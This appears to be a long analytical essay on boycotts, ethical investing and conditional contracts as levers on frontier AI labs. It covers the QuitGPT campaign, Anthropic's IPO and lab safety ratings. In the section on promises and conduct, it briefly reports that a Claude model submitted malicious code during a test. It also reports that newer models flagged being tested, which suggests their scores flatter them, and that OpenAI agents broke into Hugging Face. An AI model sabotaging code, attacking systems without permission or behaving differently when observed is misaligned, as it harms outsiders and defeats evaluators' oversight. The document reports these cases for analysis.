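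The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, an essay promoting the boycott, argues that the great boycotts of the past worked because taking part was easy. Switching vendors has that advantage over refusing AI, but it only judges vendors relative to each other. Anthropic was still willing to work with the military within its stated limits, so a customer who objects to all military work would have had to leave both OpenAI and Anthropic.

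### What the counter counted

The number on QuitGPT's website rose very quickly:

| Time in 2026 | People who had "taken action," according to QuitGPT |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 |
| Late February | 1.2 million |
| Early March | 1.5 million |
| About a week after the Pentagon deal | 2.5 million |
| Later | 4 million to 4.5 million |

Most of these people probably hadn't canceled a subscription. The 1.5 million included people who had canceled, signed up on the website or shared the campaign on social media, according to FeedBagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal*. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) describes the 2.5 million in much the same way. A commenter in the online discussion *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt* noticed that visitors to the site could tick several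 boxes, only one of which was for canceling, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who had ticked any of them. By the time the counter reached four million, it also included social media share counts, according to the site's explanation in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

The organizers' figures for cancellations are much smaller. When the counter was at 700,000, they said tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Around the same time, TechRadar reported just over 17,000 pledges from people who had canceled or promised to.

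Months later, in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations and reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. If each of those subscribers paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The $1.5 billion can't be a measured drop in OpenAI's market price, because its shares weren't trading on a stock exchange. The organizers may have multiplied the lost subscription revenue by a valuation ratio. At the ratio of 31 from the previous section, $48 million a year comes to almost exactly $1.5 billion. As that section explained, a fall in valuation costs a lab far less than the full amount.

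Even a much larger boycott would have been hard to notice in OpenAI's revenue. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagined that 10 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users left and that 5% of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or a third of one percent of its revenue target for 2026.

Most of those who left were free users, according to Alberto. Free users consume computing power, so losing one might save the lab money in the short run. But the lab also loses someone who could have seen advertisements or subscribed later.

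### Why the effect is so hard to measure

OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion in late 2025 and had roughly doubled by the third quarter of 2026. The boycott didn't stop OpenAI from growing, but OpenAI might have grown faster without it. Losing 200,000 subscriptions would cost the company $12 million a quarter, far too little to notice in quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

The app figures show a sharper reaction. US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app jumped by 295% after the Pentagon deal and downloads fell by 13%, according to Alberto, while the organizers claim a rise in uninstalls of almost 600%. Neither uninstall percentage is much use without the normal daily number of uninstalls. A 295% rise would mean 29,500 extra uninstalls if the normal number were 10,000, and 295,000 if it were 100,000. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website or come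 back later.

Other events may also have drawn customers to Claude. It ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it had stayed in the top ten since then, so it was already popular before the Pentagon dispute. The dispute then put Anthropic in the news for days, which would have attracted customers even if nobody had organized a boycott. Tom's Guide also found users complaining about the quality of ChatGPT's writing and about getting ethics lectures when they asked for code.

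ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps had been falling for a year before that, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Over the same period, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%, a combined gain about equal to ChatGPT's loss. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was one of the biggest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign, so people who switched to Grok were presumably not protesting against OpenAI's ties to Trump.

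To isolate the boycott's effect, researchers would need a comparison group. Suppose monthly cancellations rose from 4% to 6% of subscribers in cities where many people had shared QuitGPT's posts, and from 4% to 5.5% in similar cities where few had. The campaign would then account for about half a percentage point of the two-point increase. Nobody seems to have published such a study. It would require subscription records that only OpenAI has, and cities where many people share such posts probably differ in other ways too.

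### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its contract. On March 2, a few days after announcing the deal, Altman said the company would add wording barring intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also admitted that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal had looked opportunistic. QuitGPT's organizers cite a similar admission at a staff meeting as evidence that public pressure works.

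They may be right, but journalists and lawyers had also criticized the contract's wording, and some of OpenAI's own employees, who are harder to replace than customers, had publicly supported Anthropic's position. The change also came so soon that OpenAI could hardly have known how many subscribers it would lose. If the boycott helped, it probably did so through bad publicity, which is how King found most successful boycotts work.

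The new wording also met only part of what the campaign wanted. OpenAI kept the contract, and the copy of QuitGPT's website ties the end of the boycott to a demand headed "Stop Buying Elections," which the amendment didn't address. Another copy of the website describes a broader aim, to make an example of ChatGPT so that other chief executives would "think twice" before working with Trump. A company has little reason to give in to a campaign that wants to make an example of it, though its rivals might still learn from what happens.

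The customers who switched also rewarded Anthropic for a decision that had cost it money, so their purchases resemble the conditional purchases in the model by Edmans and his co-authors. The size of the reward is unclear. About 830,000 people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million, the most that the Pentagon deal was worth. That is more than four times the number of cancellations the organizers claim, and not everyone who canceled went to Claude. But Anthropic's paid subscriptions more than doubled between the start of 2026 and early March, and a reputation for keeping to its limits may have helped it with business customers too.

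Few of these customers seem to have chosen Claude because they thought Anthropic was less likely to cause a catastrophe. The case shows that people will switch AI vendors over ethics when they have a good substitute, but it's weak evidence about how they would respond to technical safety measures, which are much harder to explain on social media.

### Who the foundations paid

Investors had been making a similar choice since 2024, when three American philanthropies (the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation) bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million. This was a fairly pure case of best-in-class investing, because the three thought Anthropic's mission fit their own and set it apart from an industry that cared only about profit, as Ellmen (2026) reports in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*.

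Anthropic almost certainly got none of the money. The foundations paid $30 a share in a larger auction, the same price at which the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, was selling its Anthropic shares that year. The estate had to raise cash for FTX's creditors. Someone else would very likely have bought the foundations' shares if the foundations hadn't, since they were less than 1% of the roughly 29.5 million that the estate sold in March 2024 alone.

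The purchase may still have done some good. Well-known foundations were endorsing a company that had accepted limits on its pursuit of profit, and other investors may have noticed. But the profit could matter more. The shares had risen about 50-fold by October 2026, which would make the stake worth around $375 million if the foundations kept all of it. They can spend that on grants, including grants to groups that monitor AI companies. An ordinary investor who bought the shares to make money could also fund such grants.

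### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, was different because most of the money went to the company. Investors who thought Anthropic was the best lab could now finance it, and those who thought no lab should build more powerful models could refuse.

Anthropic itself gave ethical investors a reason to hesitate. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and an optimist can read the warning as candor. For someone who accepts the complicity argument, the warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim they didn't know about the risks.

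Some critics wanted Anthropic's IPO stopped or delayed. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) covers a petition from people who accused the company of retreating on its promises about regulation. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay over safety concerns (Investing.com, *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). The group says it also asked Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On November 10, it wrote to prospective investors to urge caution.

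Going to the banks was a sensible tactic. Only a handful manage a sale like this one, while thousands of investors can buy the shares, so a bank is much harder to replace than an investor. Green and Vallee found the same advantage in coal lending. But coal lenders had committed to written policies, and there is no sign that Anthropic's banks had one that ruled out frontier AI.

The ratings firm Morningstar Sustainalytics was also wary, and labeled Anthropic "high risk". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise pre-IPO*, describes researchers and investors raising red flags in the days before trading began. Lupu (2026), in *Sustainalytics*, explains that business ethics weighed heavily in the firm's rating. Nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion in computing commitments were with suppliers that have their own AI ambitions, such as Alphabet and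 Amazon, some of which are also its investors. If a supplier is also a part-owner and a competitor, outsiders can't easily tell whose interests a contract serves.

Lupu found that Anthropic disclosed a good deal about safety, privacy and cybersecurity but less about conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance. A Sustainalytics risk rating is meant to measure how much poorly managed problems threaten a company's value, not how much the company threatens other people. So an investor worried mainly about dangerous AI could accept the rating and still think Anthropic was the best lab.

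A best-in-class investor also needs to know how Anthropic compares with its rivals. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic's risk profile with OpenAI's, partly through two events from 2026. A government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These events are hard to weigh against each other because the first mainly shows that a government can interrupt a lab's business and the second that a lab failed to control its own systems.

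The objections had no visible effect on the price. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), 980 million shares sold at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion, and they closed the first day at $97.17. At that price the shares were worth almost $14 billion more than the buyers had paid, so plenty of other people were willing to buy any shares that an ethical investor refused. An investor who turned down $100 million of shares probably didn't reduce the amount Anthropic raised.

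### Beliefs that could rule a company out

Investors who want to buy the best lab and investors who want to avoid every lab both need to decide what would change their minds. Few have done so, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). Ben Caldecott, a sustainable-finance researcher at Oxford, wants investors to write down their beliefs about AI before they buy. Those beliefs would guide what investors ask of a company and how they vote, and could "rule a company out".

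He and his co-workers have written 15 questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five are about frontier development, such as whether to slow it down and whether labs should submit to independent audits. Three are about concentrated power, and seven are about uses of AI, including military work. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 32,768 possible sets of beliefs, though people's answers tend to be correlated.

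Big investors have so far avoided these disagreements. In October 2026, a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets published joint expectations for companies, including board oversight and evidence that AI policies are working. Caldecott thinks the statement was important, but points out that it takes no position on questions such as who should pay when AI replaces workers. A lab could meet all the expectations by having a policy, regardless of what was in it.

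Beliefs alone may not settle whether to buy Anthropic shares. An investor who thinks AI development should slow down could buy them because the company has called for limits on the whole industry, or refuse because it keeps releasing new models. To decide, the investor needs a test that a company can fail, such as "We won't own a lab that trains a more capable model without an independent audit." A lab that fails the test could become eligible again by passing it later.

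Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, summarizes an attempt to assess the company against fixed thresholds instead of against its rivals. He and Jakob Thomä listed 45 "boundaries" beyond which AI's contribution to social instability would outweigh its benefits. They found that Anthropic's business directly touches 20 of them:

| Anthropic's likely effect | Number of boundaries |
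|---|---|
| May ease pressure | 4 |
| Points both ways | 8 |
| May add pressure | 8 |

They credit Anthropic for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance, for its safeguards against biological weapons and for publishing accounts of incidents. Their concerns are that its agents may displace workers and that it has promised to pay for computing capacity, which gives it a reason to sell as much AI as it can. They also found no figure for its energy use or emissions.

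This table doesn't show that Anthropic does more harm than good, because the counts give every boundary the same weight. Preventing a biological attack could count for no more than taking readers away from news websites. But the approach avoids the main weakness of a ranking, because a lab can't improve its result just by having worse competitors.

### Leaving out a fifth of the market

Avoiding AI is much more expensive for an investor than avoiding tobacco. By Caldecott's count, seven companies tied to AI (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceXAI) make up roughly 20% of the MSCI World index, which tracks large companies in rich countries. Nvidia and Broadcom mainly sell chips, so an investor who objected only to building frontier models could keep them.

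If those seven companies return 10 percentage points more than the rest of the index in a year, an investor who leaves them all out falls two points behind, or $20,000 on a $1 million portfolio. The earlier estimate for sin stocks was about $600 a year. If the seven return 10 points less, the investor comes out $20,000 ahead. Many pension funds can't risk a gap that large in either direction, because their managers are supposed to stay close to the index.

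In return, the investor gets very little influence. Suppose investors holding 2% of wealth exclude the seven companies, and the companies' returns have a correlation of 0.9 with those of other companies. Under Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, the seven companies' cost of capital then rises by about half a basis point.

Many sustainable funds would have to sell a lot of technology shares. Ellmen explains that they built up large holdings from the early 2000s on because the companies brought good returns and seemed to do little harm to the climate. A low rating doesn't necessarily keep a company out of an ordinary index. MSCI gave SpaceX, which owns xAI, its lowest possible ethical rating the day before the company's share sale in June 2026, according to Eco-Business' *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*. By October, SpaceX was one of the seven companies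 on Caldecott's list.

Norway's state fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, has excluded companies on ethical grounds for two decades. In August 2025, it excluded the machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli forces used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The government worried that the same reasoning could apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell cloud computing to Israel. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg argued that without the largest technology companies, the fund would no longer be a broad index fund.

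In November 2025, the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund, and the government gave a committee until October 2026 to review the guidelines. Existing exclusions, such as those of tobacco makers, remained in place.

The dispute was about war and human rights rather than the dangers of frontier AI, but it shows that an exclusion policy can weaken when its target is large. The Norwegian fund could give up Caterpillar with little effect on its returns. When the same principle could have required it to sell some of its largest holdings, politicians changed the process before it produced a decision. A large technology company that saw this has less reason to fear exclusion, whatever rules the fund adopts next.

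### Refusing every lab

Organizations that refuse all frontier labs are hard to find. No large investment fund seems to have announced such a policy, and most groups that want to halt frontier AI focus on laws and protests rather than purchasing.

The clearest refusals come from people who make things. In April 2024, the volunteers who run Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI language tools. They worried about copyright and about code that looks right but isn't. They also had ethical objections, including the industry's energy and water use, its harm to workers, and the help it gives spammers. In August 2024, the company behind the drawing app Procreate promised not to put generative AI in its products, saying the technology was built on theft from artists.

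None of these objections depends on which lab is safest, because they concern how the whole industry trains its models and how people use them. They also concern harms that are already happening, not future catastrophes. Neither policy withholds much money from the labs, since a Gentoo volunteer, for example, can still pay for a chatbot at work.

Gentoo's governing council said it could reconsider its ban if someone made the case for a tool that avoided the copyright, quality and ethical problems. That gives AI developers a fixed standard to meet, like the 15-kilogram limit in the oil example, although they are unlikely to change their tools for one small software project.

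## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

Findings from investing apply to AI only where the same conditions hold. For example, coal companies struggled to replace their banks, and a ton of carbon does the same damage no matter who emits it. Neither condition clearly holds for frontier AI. Buyers must also judge a lab's safety largely from what the lab chooses to disclose.

### Can a buyer find the safest lab?

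The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. These are the results for five of the companies:

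| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic came first, but about three-fifths of its lead over OpenAI, based on the letter grades, comes from governance and information sharing. The two companies got the same grade for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A buyer who mainly fears losing control of AI would find no clear leader in this table.

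The index measures what companies disclose better than what they do. The institute can't verify companies' claims, so it assumes official reports are true, and it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. Labs rarely publish how well they protect their models from theft, so the index leaves that out. Two areas come closer to measuring conduct: risk assessment, which covers tests companies have run, and current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military work. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before some of the year's most serious incidents.

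Another rating covers only companies' written safety policies, so a company could earn points for a promise it never kept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

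An older scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), also ranked Anthropic first, with 27% to Google DeepMind's 21% and OpenAI's 17%. But Google DeepMind scored higher on planning, preparing for extreme security threats and preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Those three categories made up 39% of the total weight, and a buyer who cared only about them would have picked Google DeepMind.

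Three ratings agree on first place, whereas ESG agencies often disagree. But the three ratings aren't independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one area, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested models instead of documents, trying to get four leading models to help with serious attacks. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attempt, while those from Google and xAI didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tied for first place, and Google DeepMind was much further behind than in the index. The test covers only deliberate misuse, and FAR.AI warns that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

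A buyer can therefore use ratings to avoid the worst labs, but they don't settle which of the top two or three is safest.

### What the labs promised and what they did

A buyer who chooses a lab for its safety pledges depends on the lab to keep them, and has no way to restore a pledge the lab abandons. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

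Even a fairly precise promise can be hard to check. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

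In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and the company conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

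METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The uncertainty is wide, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

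In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but customers still have to take the conclusion on trust, which is harder because METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusion.

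Anthropic has also published bad news about itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safeguards for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists new definitions for two of its danger thresholds. A lab that redefines a threshold as its models approach it may have learned something, or may be making the rule easier to pass.

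In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test, though the institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their real conduct may have improved less than their scores. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR investigated how they behaved, reasoned and worked together. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in FAR.AI's test, but both had trained models that attacked outsiders without permission, and these incidents don't show which lab is safer.

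The record also contains more bad news about labs that let outsiders examine them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A lab that refuses such studies will appear to have fewer problems. If buyers penalize every problem that a lab admits, labs will admit fewer of them, so it makes more sense to penalize labs that refuse outside checks.

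### Is the leader good enough?

Alder could rank first in the oil sector and still fail the absolute standard of 15 kilograms a barrel. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also graded AI companies against absolute standards, and the best overall grade was a C+. They judged even the better attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate". One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", or selling a product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, the safest lab is only slightly safer than the others on those risks, which weakens the case for buying from it.

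A buyer could set a standard well above today's leader by requiring only practices that at least one company has already adopted. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. Anthropic, the highest scorer, got 34%.

Labs increasingly judge themselves by a relative standard. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust requirements based on what competitors do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with covering both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from everyone else's models.

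The marginal risk from one lab's model can be much lower than the total risk to the public. Suppose three labs sell equally capable models, and any one of them alone would create a 10% chance of a disastrous attack this year because attackers could use it. When two are already on sale, the third adds almost no risk. Each lab could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the public faces a 10% risk.

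A leader that fails an absolute standard might still deserve support if it makes the whole field safer. A careful lab with the most capable models can study dangers that don't appear in weaker ones. Other labs can also adopt its methods. FAR.AI built its proposed minimum standard from defenses that some developers already use, and Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that the same commitment would be impractical. Governments may listen more to a lab that builds the technology than to a critic who doesn't. Customers who choose the careful lab also aren't paying a careless one.

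The opposing argument is that even a careful lab adds a competitor to the race. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which leads to better models, which bring in more revenue. He calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, with Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is consistent with this cycle. Some of the index's reviewers described both companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.

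The two sides disagree mostly about what the other labs would do if the careful one slowed down or disappeared, which no rating measures. The weakened pledges support the racing argument, since labs have cited their competitors as a reason to keep going. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support a slowdown. But, as the Future of Life Institute notes, they would do so only if other companies stopped at the same time, and neither promised to go first.

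### When one lab is enough to cause a disaster

If Dogwood emits 50,000 fewer tons of carbon dioxide, total emissions fall by that amount even if the other oil firms change nothing. Some AI harms probably add up this way. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice half as often as another, each customer who switches to it reduces the harm a little. But a single lab that loses control of a powerful system could cause a catastrophe whatever the other labs do.

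The invented labs Ginkgo (the leader) and Hazel (the laggard) show how much this matters. Each has sales of $1 billion a year. Consider two risk profiles:

- **Steady harm.** Harm grows in step with sales. Ginkgo causes 2,000 units a year and Hazel 4,000, for a total of 6,000.
- **Catastrophe.** Each year, Ginkgo has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Hazel has a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or 5.92%.

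Customers now move $100 million of business from Hazel to Ginkgo.

| Risk profile | How the labs respond | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | Harm follows sales | 6,000 units | 5,800 units |
| Catastrophe | Each lab's risk follows its sales | 5.92% | 5.72% |
| Catastrophe | Ginkgo's risk rises to 2.2%, Hazel's stays at 4% | 5.92% | 6.11% |
| Catastrophe | Ginkgo's risk rises to 2.2%, Hazel rushes and its risk rises to 5% | 5.92% | 7.09% |
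| Catastrophe | Ginkgo's risk rises to 2.2%, Hazel gives up frontier AI | 5.92% | 2.20% |

If each lab's risk rises and falls with its sales, catastrophic risk works much like emissions, and moving the business cuts the total by about 3% in both profiles. But the risk may instead depend on whether a lab can train a dangerous model at all. Training costs the same however many customers the model later attracts, and Hazel can probably still afford it with $900 million of sales. In that case, moving the business doesn't reduce Hazel's risk, and the extra money helps Ginkgo go faster.

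Nearly all the benefit in that case comes from the possibility that Hazel quits. If Hazel otherwise carries on as before, the move lowers the total risk only if it has at least a 5% chance of making Hazel quit. That is a high estimate for the effect of losing a tenth of its sales, and far too high for the effect of losing one customer.

By the same numbers, a careful lab has to reduce its competitor's risk to justify its existence. Without Ginkgo, the total risk would be Hazel's 4%. Adding Ginkgo lowers that total only if Ginkgo cuts Hazel's risk to about 2%, by winning customers, sharing safety methods or helping to pass laws. If competition from Ginkgo makes Hazel hurry instead, the total risk rises.

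Deliberate misuse follows a different pattern. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available. Even if 95% of honest customers moved to Ginkgo, an attacker could still open an account with Hazel. Reducing this risk requires Hazel to improve, so customers could do more by promising to buy from Hazel once it meets a minimum standard than by buying from Ginkgo.

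### Would refusing every lab work?

The lending research suggested seven conditions for effective exclusion. The table applies these conditions, and three findings that matter for rewarding the best firms, to AI labs.

| Finding from investing | Facts about AI | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion works better if the firm needs outside money. | OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its costs. Anthropic has large reserves. | Exclusion by investors, especially at OpenAI |
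| Those who leave must supply much of the money. | No large group of customers or investors refuses every lab. | Neither, until more join |
| Replacing them must be slow or expensive. | Revenue is growing fast, and Anthropic's share sale found plenty of buyers. | Neither, because each buyer's choice matters less |
| The policy must be specific and easy to check. | "No frontier AI" is hard to apply to software with AI inside it. | Conditional buying |
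| Those who adopt the policy must follow it. | Employees can use personal accounts. | Best-in-class, since staff have less reason to cheat |
| The firm mustn't be able to pass the activity on. | Researchers can move to another lab. | Neither |
| Whatever replaces the product must do less harm. | The replacement could be human work or a less careful lab's model. | Exclusion for the first, best-in-class for the second |
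| Investors must be able to see which firms are better. | Ratings separate strong labs from weak ones but don't settle the order at the top. | Best-in-class, to avoid the worst labs |
| Moving business to a cleaner firm must reduce total harm. | This is likely for everyday harms and doubtful for catastrophes. | Best-in-class for the first, often exclusion for the second |
| Firms must know what will earn the reward. | Customers can write terms into contracts. | Conditional buying |

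Fast growth is the biggest difference from coal. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a permanent loss of 1% of its revenue would set the company back by about two and a half days. If growth slowed to 5% a quarter, the same loss would set it back by about 19 days. A boycott would therefore have more force in a downturn, when labs might also find it harder to raise money.

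Customers are also among the easiest parties for a lab to replace. Labs have many thousands of them, but only a few companies can supply advanced chips and data centers at the scale labs need. A refusal by one of those suppliers would be more like the banks' exit from coal. But the suppliers have little reason to refuse, since several own shares in the labs or sell AI themselves.

A company that refuses every lab has to decide whether to also refuse products built on the labs' models. Its office software, search engine and customer-service system may all contain a frontier model, so canceling its direct subscriptions could leave most of its AI use in place. Wells Fargo's loosely worded policy on mountaintop mining had a similar gap.

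Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company that runs one on its own computers may pay the developer nothing. That satisfies a buyer who wants to withhold money from labs. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish such models, got failing grades in the index, and someone who objects to frontier AI as such might not want to use their work even for free. A useful policy would state whether it covers direct purchases, AI inside other products and free models.

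### Naming the terms

A buyer can also tell a lab exactly what would win or end the contract. This is conditional buying, the customer's version of the promise to buy Cedar's shares after a cleanup. It lets the lab know why it won, which it may never learn if the buyer simply picks the top-ranked lab. It also gives a rejected lab a way to qualify again.

Good terms concern facts that a customer can check. The Future of Life Institute's findings suggest several:

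| Possible term | What the customer can check | Why a buyer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test a new model before most staff can use it. | The dates of testing and internal release | OpenAI disclosed that outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use. |
| Executives can't overrule the safety board. | The lab's published framework | OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. |
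| An independent auditor checks whether the lab follows its framework. | The auditor's report | Reviewers found no formal audit at Google DeepMind. |
| The lab publishes its whistleblowing policy. | The policy | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so. |

Buyers could also protect outside reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes terms under which Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to rely on its restraint. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Buyers could require every lab to give reviewers at least that right.

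A contract can also strengthen a law. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, which is a small sum for a frontier lab. A customer's contract could make the same violation grounds for cancelling. However, labs may respond by writing vaguer frameworks, and many already use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

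One customer probably can't get a large lab to change much, since even a $10 million contract is a tiny part of its revenue. But a lab often pays for a safety measure only once, however many customers ask for it. Suppose outside testing would cost Hazel $20 million a year, and it makes $2 million of profit on each $10 million contract. If ten customers each required the testing in their contracts, the profit from those contracts would cover it. An eleventh customer would benefit without asking for anything, so each buyer has a reason to leave the demand to others.

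The customers also have to be willing to leave. If a hospital has built its records system around one model, the lab may doubt that the hospital would cancel over a missed audit. Setting up a second supplier in advance makes the threat to cancel more believable, and making the threat publicly makes it more embarrassing to back down.

Governments have already attached conditions like these to AI purchases, though the best-known examples aren't about preventing catastrophes. A July 2025 executive order told US agencies to require in their contracts that language models be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks the terms gets time to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product.

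Powerful customers can also use conditional buying to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon, for example, pushed for fewer limits when it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes." Anthropic's refusal shows that a customer's conditions can fail to change a lab that cares more about the issue than about the money.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a requirement for public contracts. That would suit the problem of misuse, because the standard is absolute and is aimed at the weakest models. A lab that failed could learn which known attacks it needed to stop, and its competitors' defenses would show that those attacks can be stopped.

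The clothing industry has tried something similar. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands signed a binding agreement on factory safety. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. The brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, but they also promised to keep up their orders in the country for the first two years, so owners had some assurance that repairs would pay off. Factories later fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

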